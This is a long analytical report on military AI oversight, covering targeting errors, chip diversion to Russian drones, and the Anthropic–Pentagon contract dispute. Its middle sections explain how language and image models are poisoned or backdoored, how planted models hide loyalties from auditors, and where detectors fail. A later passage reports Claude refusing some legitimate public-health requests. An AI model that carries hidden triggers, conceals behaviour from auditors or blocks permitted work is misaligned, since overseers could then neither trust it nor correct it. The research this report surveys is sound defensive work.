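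People approved the strike, and if the sources are right, they had a label and a warning not to rely on it. Pictures from December 2025 show people apparently playing in the school's yard, so a recent image might have been enough to stop the attack. More oversight would probably have helped if it had meant looking at the site again, but not if it had only added another signature to the same file.

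The software's warning was correct and people overrode it, which does not fit the usual picture of automation bias. Something similar happened in 1988, when the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

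Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. The military has also been slow to learn from the failure. CNN reported that a standard third stage of review had not begun by early July, though an official replied that a separate, independent investigation had replaced it. CNN also reported that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had told investigators. This kept other officers who were still choosing targets from learning from those interviews.

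### The changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more public information about civilian life near targets and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

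The tighter rules probably matter most. Commanders had already received warnings before Minab, so another warning will help only if someone is required to act on it. Maven also cannot correct an outdated entry in the military's main databases, so the same wrong label can come back unless a person fixes it there. The Pentagon has published no figures on how many bad targets the new checks have caught.

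The early use of Maven in Somalia gives no reason to assume that the software protects civilians by itself. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm there, which increased. Maven may not have caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and carried out many more.

AI can also introduce errors. In September 2026, CNN reported on a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship that had been produced with AI assistance. "Assistance" implies that a person was involved, but that person may not have been able to check each statement. Because false statements in a finished report look the same as true ones, a second reader would need a link from each claim to the picture or intercepted message behind it, and time to open the link.

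### Eighty-six seconds

The war in Iran shows how little time reviewers can have. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. If a system recommended 1,000 targets in a day and one in ten was wrong, the rate the Israeli officers gave for Lavender, reviewers would receive about 42 recommendations an hour, about four of them wrong.

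| Reviewers on duty around the clock | Time for each recommendation | Errors each reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | about 4 an hour |
| 5 | 7 minutes | about 4 every five hours |
| 21 | 30 minutes | about 1 every five hours |

An error rate of one in ten may be optimistic. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 percent overall for human analysts, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The software has presumably improved since, and recognising an object is only one step in recommending a target.

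The West Point results suggest, very roughly, that about 31 of the 100 daily errors would get through. Cadets misidentified 23 percent of the practice aircraft without any advice, and a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the machine has no reason to correct it. Wrong advice led cadets to give up their own answer in another 8 percent of cases. The real number could be much higher or lower because identifying buildings is a different task from identifying aircraft silhouettes, but the larger share comes from people who would have been wrong anyway. Teaching reviewers to distrust the machine doesn't help in those cases, where they need better pictures.

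Half an hour might be enough to open a recent satellite image, compare it with the old one and search for a school's name. Checking 1,000 targets this way would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. The Pentagon can hardly claim to lack the staff, since more than 100,000 of its personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Kahn and colleagues also cite a study in which 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Trained image analysts are scarcer than users of the software, but the army could use a little of the labour it saves on finding targets to check them.

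Commanders may still refuse to wait, because a missile launcher can drive away within half an hour. But schools and naval bases can't move, so the case for haste is weakest for the kind of target involved in the Minab error.

### Designs with a measured effect

Advocates of human oversight by design answer that the oversight in these cases was badly designed, so the failures don't prove that human overseers are useless. The Patriot crews had no second source, and commanders in the Iran war could apparently click past a warning. The reply is partly fair, but advocates still need to name designs that work better, and researchers have tested several alternatives.

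One way to help overseers catch errors is to make them commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar obstacles, such as a forced wait, on 199 participants. The obstacles reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. But participants liked the most effective versions least, so staff at a busy headquarters would be tempted to switch them off. Committing first is also not enough on its own, since participants in all three aircraft and drone experiments did so and some still deferred to the machine.

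Explanations have often failed to help people catch an AI's errors. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which concluded that the best designs prompt people to verify the output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Showing the drone pilot "truck, because of wheels and cargo bed" may therefore do more harm than showing a sharper picture.

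Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that two-person crews in a simulated flight task made about as many automation errors as people working alone. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. The West Point experiment could not measure how often people missed unflagged problems. Such misses may be the more dangerous error for a targeting officer, because software that has no record of a school will not flag it.

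Showing how confident the system is at each moment has helped in at least one setting. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a simulator a decision aid for wing icing. Pilots who saw its confidence change over time stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. This supports the uncertainty display on the example drone, provided that its scores are accurate. The display would not have saved the school, because the confidence score for an old database entry does not fall with age unless somebody programs it to.

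Reviewers can also practise on planted errors. Airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert, and Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. A targeting cell could likewise plant files that list a hospital as a barracks and count how many its reviewers catch. No army has published such a figure.

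The simplest design for preventing errors like the one in Minab is software that blocks a target instead of only showing a warning. It would refuse to forward any fixed target whose latest image was older than, say, 30 days. A commander could still override the block, but would have to sign their name and give a written reason. Skitka and colleagues found in another experiment that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, so requiring a signature might prevent some errors, as well as leaving a record for investigators.

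## Do audits find diverted parts and hidden behaviour?

An audit has to find a problem early enough for someone to act on it. The best-documented test of whether audits catch diverted parts involves a small Nvidia computer that Ukrainian investigators keep finding in Russian drones and missiles. For tampered models, the evidence comes mostly from experiments in which researchers plant a backdoor and then look for it.

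### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, about six Russian Molniya fixed-wing attack drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men in their forties.

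The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on August 24. A summary by the independent Russian news site Meduza, *NYT* (2026), lists Ukrainian experts' reasons for thinking that no pilot had chosen the final target. The drones had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting radio signals, and investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside. An operator had apparently programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks chose what to hit. Bondar, the CSIS researcher, told the newspaper that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

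Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. The reporters photographed modules from two other drones that had failed to explode, but the article does not show the wreck of the one that killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin, so there is little doubt about the computer. The fatal drone's autonomy is a reasonable inference, since a drone without an antenna cannot receive a pilot's confirmation. The deaths seem to have resulted from bad flying, because the drone never reached the tank it had presumably selected.

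Because the Russian builders had not encrypted the module, the investigators could read the terrain pictures that the drone used to navigate and the code that specified which objects it should attack. If the builders had encrypted these files and kept the key out of the drone's storage, the investigators could have examined little besides the hardware. Armies can use encryption to protect their own drones, but it makes wreckage harder to audit when other builders use it too.

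### Where the modules turned up

Investigators have found Nvidia Jetson modules in at least five types of Russian attack weapon. The Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars. The table's sources are Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) and, for the Lancet, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia*.

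| Weapon | What investigators found or concluded |
|---|---|
| Molniya attack drone | a Jetson Orin that could choose a target near a programmed destination |
| V2U attack drone | a Chinese mini-computer, the Leetop A203, built around a Jetson Orin |
| Shahed-136 attack drone, version with a camera | a similar module, found in June 2025, that compares the camera's picture with stored models |
| S-71M Monochrome cruise missile | a Jetson Orin, announced in August 2026, which may mean that the missile uses AI |
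| Lancet attack drone | a Jetson module that helps the drone identify and follow targets |

Ukraine's military intelligence service lists foreign components found in weapons in a public database, War & Sanctions. On November 13, 2026, its *Foreign components in weapons* page listed 6,377 components from 214 weapons, up from 6,107 components from 208 weapons six weeks earlier. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, found only nine records for Nvidia. More than nine individual weapons may have contained Nvidia parts, because a single record can describe a component of a drone that Russia builds by the thousand.

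The markings on a part also help to date its diversion. The Insider reports that the module in the S-71M dates from March 2025, while HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* reports October 2025. Ukraine announced the find in August 2026, so the module got from the factory to the wreckage in at most 17 months, or at most 10 if the later date is right. Both dates are well after Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, so Russia is getting new modules and not just using up old stock.

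### The routes

Customs records show how Nvidia goods reach Russia. On December 6, 2026, the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Russian companies had bought Nvidia components worth more than €100 million since the full-scale invasion. More than 300 companies had supplied them from countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China, and some shipments had left directly from European countries, according to *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн* (2026), a summary by the Ukrainian news agency УНН. Most of the suppliers shipped only once, according to Morales (2026) in *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*. The purchase total covers all kinds of Nvidia components, and nobody has published how much of it went into weapons.

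The Standard's *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing* reports that Hong Kong companies shipped $17.6 million of Nvidia goods to Russia between August and December 2023, including an earlier Jetson model. Two shipments, together worth $2.79 million, went to one Moscow company from a sender whose address was a secretarial office in Hong Kong's business district. A seller who checked that address would have had good reason to ask questions.

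Nvidia replied that it does not sell the modules in Russia or design them for military use, that many resellers offer used ones, and that "we cannot track products after they are sold". It promised to act against any customer that violates US export controls. Its claim about tracking is plausible, because most countries can import ordinary chips freely and a module may change hands several times before anyone breaks a rule. But Nvidia decides what its authorized distributors have to record, and it could require them to note the serial number and buyer of every module they sell in bulk. Investigators who found a serial number in a wrecked weapon would then have somewhere to start. Jackson notes that few people have tried publicly to trace how the particular modules in these weapons reached Russia.

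### Tracing without prevention

So far, the audits have mostly established what had already happened. Nearly 80 of the 300 or so companies in Yle's data later came under US or EU sanctions. Sanctions do little harm to a company set up for a single shipment, and another company can make the next shipment. Shipments averaged only about $360,000 per company, small enough to resemble an ordinary order from a robotics firm.

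The controls may at least have raised prices. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia* finds that the value of Russia's imports of the most sensitive components rose after the invasion while their weight fell slightly. This suggests that Russian buyers paid more for the same things, though they may also have bought better chips. But higher prices are unlikely to keep a useful module out of a drone. If a $400 module cost three times as much in Moscow, the extra $800 would be half the $1,600 that AI guidance could be worth per drone at Bondar's hit rates.

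The few identifiable companies that handle the goods, mainly Nvidia and its distributors, would have to prevent diversion. At present they have little reason to spend money on it. A Texas lawsuit by Ukrainians injured in Russian airstrikes could change that. The plaintiffs want to hold American semiconductor companies liable for the parts in the weapons, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that a judge was about to hear arguments on whether state law allows it. If courts made sellers pay for injuries, any weapon wreckage with a legible serial number could become evidence, and distributors would have to weigh the risk of liability against the profit on an unusual order.

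### Conflict minerals

The United States has tried a large audit regime for components that pass through many suppliers. A 2010 law aimed to stop armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from financing themselves with tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Companies listed on US stock exchanges whose products need these metals must ask their suppliers where the metals came from and report the answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule does not prohibit companies from buying from mines that armed groups control.

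The SEC expected the rule to cost about 6,000 companies $3 billion to $4 billion initially, or roughly $500,000 to $670,000 each, and $207 million to $609 million a year afterwards. Only about 1,300 companies filed reports in 2014, the first year, so the total was probably lower. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined a sample of those reports. It estimated that 67 percent of the companies that had investigated their suppliers could not tell whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbours, and none could tell whether the minerals had financed armed groups. Companies told the GAO that they struggled to get answers from suppliers. The following year, about half the companies could say whether their minerals came from the region, but later filings showed little further progress.

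In 2024 the GAO reported no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It also found that the rule was associated with a spread of violence around small gold mines, perhaps because gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three metals. The war has many causes, so the finding does not prove that disclosure is useless, but the rule has shown little benefit for the money spent on it.

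Chips should be easier to trace than ore, because a smelter mixes tin from many mines, whereas a Jetson module keeps its serial number, sometimes even after it explodes. The problem with gold is more relevant, because drone builders can also switch to parts that auditors watch less closely. Ukraine's database already includes parts from Chinese chipmakers such as Allwinner and HiSilicon, and a Russian workshop that could no longer get Jetsons would probably try processors like theirs, even if they were slower.

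### Models cross borders unseen

Yle's reporters could count modules and other components because each shipment crossed a border with a declared value. A small recognition model is a file of a few tens of megabytes, and anyone can send it abroad through an encrypted connection that looks like any other. The sender keeps the original, so an inspector who might notice that some of 60 chips were missing would still find every model on the supplier's server. SIPRI has good reason to make exporters' compliance depend on how they manage access to their data, because a log of who downloaded the file may be the only record of a transfer.

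If investigators recover a model from a wreck, they can try to work out its ancestry. With access to its weights, they can compare them directly with those of a known model. Training starts from random values, so the weights of two models trained separately are unlikely to match. Suppose three weights in a public model are 0.70, −0.31 and 1.12. After a workshop retrains the model, they might be 0.71, −0.30 and 1.10, whereas an unrelated model might have 0.05, 0.88 and −0.42. Someone could disguise the match by shuffling the order of the network's units without changing its answers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that can still detect shared ancestry after such shuffling.

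Investigators who can only send a model questions have weaker evidence. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether two models choose the same next word more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of those derived from another model, and 5 to 10 percent of the models it flagged were not derived from the suspected parent. Those results are accurate enough to justify starting an inquiry, but they are rather weak evidence for convicting an exporter.

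An unusual ability shared by two models can be more convincing evidence of copying than a statistic. In 2024 two Stanford students and a collaborator released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Researchers in China noticed that it could read ancient characters on bamboo strips held at Tsinghua University. They had trained their own model, MiniCPM, on unpublished scans of those strips. Llama3-V also made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

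Statistical similarity is easier to dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro with those of Alibaba's Qwen and concluded that Huawei had copied them. Huawei denied it, and no authority had set a threshold of similarity that could settle the dispute.

Distillation leaves even less to compare, because the copy has its own weights. The original's owner can help detect copying by watermarking the model's answers with a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the pattern, which they could detect with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. The owner must add the watermark before anyone collects the answers, and a copier may weaken it by rewriting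 them.

Even a perfect ancestry test would have revealed little about where the builders of the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia got its model. If the model turned out to descend from YOLO, so do models used by hobbyists and traffic engineers everywhere. Every downloaded copy of a public model is the same, so it has nothing like a chip's serial number to identify a particular copy. The tests are more useful for the border agency's secret model. Its supplier could give each customer a slightly different copy, for instance one that mislabels a particular meaningless pattern, and then check which copy the army's drones carry. However, heavy retraining might erase the mark, and two customers who compared their copies could find where they differ.

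### Two hundred and fifty documents

A very small part of a model's training data can introduce hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to the training text. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, but the attack did not work reliably with 100.

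Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The largest model here was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but 250 documents were enough to poison either one, even though they made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. Random inspection is very unlikely to find them at that rate. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model was trained on about 260 million documents, and an auditor who reads 10,000 of them has roughly a 1 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

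Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice once it happens. The experiment does not show whether a fixed number of documents could also teach a much larger model something subtler, such as writing insecure code for one particular customer. Souly and colleagues did find a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

Getting poisoned data into a training set can be cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examined large image collections that are distributed as lists of web addresses, so each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses had expired, and the paper estimated that someone could have bought enough of them for $60 to control 0.01 percent of a collection of 400 million images, or 40,000 pictures. A supply-chain record works well against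 this attack. If the publisher lists a fingerprint of every picture next to its address, the downloader's computer can reject any picture that has changed.

The workshop that builds the example drone could also inherit a backdoor from a public base model, even after retraining the model on its own combat video. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network that recognised American traffic signs and then retrained the network on Swedish ones. The backdoor survived the retraining and lowered accuracy by 25 percent on average when the trigger was present.

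### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that testing has a limit. They imagine a customer who hires a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key with which it can alter any input slightly and so change the answer. They call the backdoor undetectable if no algorithm with a realistic running time can tell the tampered classifier from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing. ("Realistic" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.)

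According to one theorem, a company can hide behaviour in a network from testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The company adds a part that treats some fine details of the input as a message with a digital signature, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature. The method works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. However, a tester who could inspect the network itself could see the added part.

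Another theorem covers testers who can see every weight and all the training data. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features. The trainer draws many random waves and then learns how much weight to give each one. The classifier adds up the weighted waves and answers "truck" if the sum is positive, for example. Each wave is a cosine, and moving a cosine by half a cycle reverses its sign:

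cos(θ + π) = −cos θ

The dishonest company chooses waves that look random but share a secret direction. A small step in that direction shifts almost every wave by about half a cycle, so a sum of +2.1 becomes roughly −2.1 and the model no longer detects the truck. Telling these waves from honest ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, because a fast solution would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The doubts about lattice problems that arose in late 2026 concerned more structured lattices, so they do not directly undermine this assumption.

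The result proves that undetectable backdoors can exist, but it doesn't imply that a bribed labeller's white diamond is one of them, because the attacker has to control the training itself. The proof for testers who see everything covers only simple networks, with random features or one hidden layer, and not the deep networks in drones and chatbots. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended it to deep networks in 2024, but only for models whose weights have gone through a strong form of scrambling called obfuscation, and an army could refuse to buy such models.

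The theorem does not protect the attacker from an audit of the training process either. If the army supplied the random numbers and had someone repeat the training with them, the dishonest company's waves would not match. A buyer may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and other colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this is possible for some kinds of task.

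### What detectors found in 2026

Most attackers will plant cruder backdoors than the theorem allows, and detectors have become better at finding them. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Blake Bullwinkel, Giorgio Severi and colleagues at Microsoft presented a scanner for language models that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner gets the model to repeat pieces of its training text, picks out short strings that might be triggers, and feeds each one back. A real trigger draws an unusual amount of the model's internal attention and changes its output in a recognisable way. The method recovered working triggers from models with up to 14 billion parameters.

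The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who only rents access cannot use it. It works best when the trigger always produces much the same output, as with the gibberish in the poisoning experiment, and less well when the hidden behaviour varies, as with insecure code. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and an attacker who had read their paper would presumably try to avoid the signs the scanner detects.

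Hidden behaviour without a fixed trigger is harder to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) consists of 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, which the models do not admit to when asked. An AI agent tried to identify each behaviour with various tools. It did best with tools that used other models to write many different questions for the model being audited. Some tools for inspecting a model's internal workings did well when tested alone but helped the agent little. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had instilled the behaviour, and it did worse on models they had trained harder to conceal it. An inspector who finds nothing therefore cannot be sure that the model has no hidden behaviour.

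The Microsoft scanner would not help with the example drone, whose model produces no text to leak. For image models, inspectors can use trigger inversion, in which a computer searches for the smallest patch that makes the model call every truck a tree. A clean model should need a large patch, while the bribed worker's model needs only something like the white diamond. TrojAI, a research programme for US intelligence agencies, tested this approach and methods that search the weights for suspicious patterns. Its final report was published in 2026. The programme also found "natural" backdoors, which are small patterns that fool a model although nobody planted them.

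Backdoor scanners sometimes flag clean models, and these false alarms matter because real backdoors are presumably rare. If an army scans 1,000 models, one of which has a backdoor, and the scanner wrongly flags 2 percent of the clean ones, it gets about 20 false alarms and at most one real detection. A procurement office could examine 20 models by hand, but a front-line workshop that releases a new version every few weeks could not.

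The workshop could more cheaply train a second small model, starting from a different public model and using frames that a different contractor labelled, and run both on the same video. One model would classify a truck with a white diamond on its roof as a tree, and the other would classify it as a truck. The workshop could investigate the disagreement without knowing about the trigger. To defeat this check, the enemy would have to bribe workers at both contractors and teach them the same trick.

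## Should the supplier or the state set the limits?

An army that distrusts a model can decline to buy it, and Congress has given the Pentagon stronger powers against suppliers that might sabotage its systems. In 2026 the Pentagon used those powers against Anthropic, whose contracts openly prohibited two military uses of its model Claude. Two courts reviewed the decision within a month of each other and reached opposite conclusions.

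### Two prohibitions and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later supplied Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Officials saw no security risk in these limits at first, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

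That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

A military operation abroad added to the distrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the question raised concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that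 the company did not object to that use.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

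Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here".

### One decision, two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, each with its own definition of a supply chain risk. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
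|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | the same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what effect | to surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its use | to surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its use |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
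| Outcome | set aside on August 27 | upheld 2–1 on September 25 |

Judge Rita Lin in California held that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 definition. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements", a description that hardly fits an American company in a contract dispute. Lin also found no sign that officials had considered less intrusive measures, although the law permits an exclusion only when none is reasonably available.

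In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something. Under these definitions, a company that trains a model to decline certain tasks manipulates it to deny a function. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

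Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the law covers subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, Congress did not mean it to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

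The majority's view of who can pose a risk is well supported, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in 2010. Henderson is more convincing than the majority about what that person has to do to pose one. A word processor whose licence expires also denies its user a function, but that doesn't make its maker a threat to national security. If the definition covers almost every software supplier, little restrains the Secretary except his own finding that an exclusion is necessary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words support a different reading.

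The courts also disagreed about free speech, so the difference between the statutes doesn't fully explain their rulings. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the appeals court's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept expanding the relationship until the negotiations failed.

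This timeline is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute, but weaker evidence about why the response went so far. Michael's memo to Hegseth listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin was also reviewing more government actions than the D.C. Circuit was, including Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on any commerce with Anthropic, for which she found no basis in the 2010 law.

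On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the label meanwhile stays in force.

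### What Anthropic could stop

Much of the dispute concerned whether Anthropic could stop Claude from working in the middle of an operation. The undisputed facts in the California order involve three distinct kinds of limit.

| Limit | Kind | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that leads the model to decline some tasks | technical | standard version | version tailored to national-security work; fixed once delivered |
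| Software that scores requests for risk | technical | can sometimes intervene | only records scores, which Anthropic cannot see |
| Usage policy | contractual | full list of prohibitions | shorter list, including the two disputed ones |

The two prohibitions were thus only contractual. If an officer had used Claude Gov to run an autonomous weapon, the usage policy would not have stopped the software. Anthropic has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model, so it would have had to learn of the use some other way, and could then at most have sued for breach of contract.

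Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the government did not rebut it. The war with Iran was an informal test of this claim. It began while Claude was still suggesting targets inside Maven, one day after Hegseth announced the label, which gave Anthropic a strong motive to use a kill switch if it had one.

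The D.C. Circuit's majority therefore considered the next version of Claude instead. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new model, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This power is real but takes much longer to have an effect. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, so they could reject a bad version and keep the old one for a while.

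The training does block some government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. A disease laboratory presumably has to ask questions that a filter against biological weapons would block. The episode shows that a safeguard can obstruct a legitimate user, but a health agency's trouble with the commercial version is weak evidence about a model built for the military.

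Testing cannot fully settle the matter, because a supplier that controls the training can hide behaviour that no practical test would find. The government's lawyer had a point when she told the judges in May that the main issue was trust (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). But the Pentagon has to trust every supplier of a large model in the same way, and it conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. A company planning secret sabotage would also have little reason to announce publicly which uses it objects to.

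### A private veto

The state's best argument is accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses force but not the chief executive of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The court's majority took a similar view, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

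Suppliers have interfered in a war before. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. He later said agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not he was right about the danger, a businessman made a decision that Ukraine's elected government thought was its own to make.

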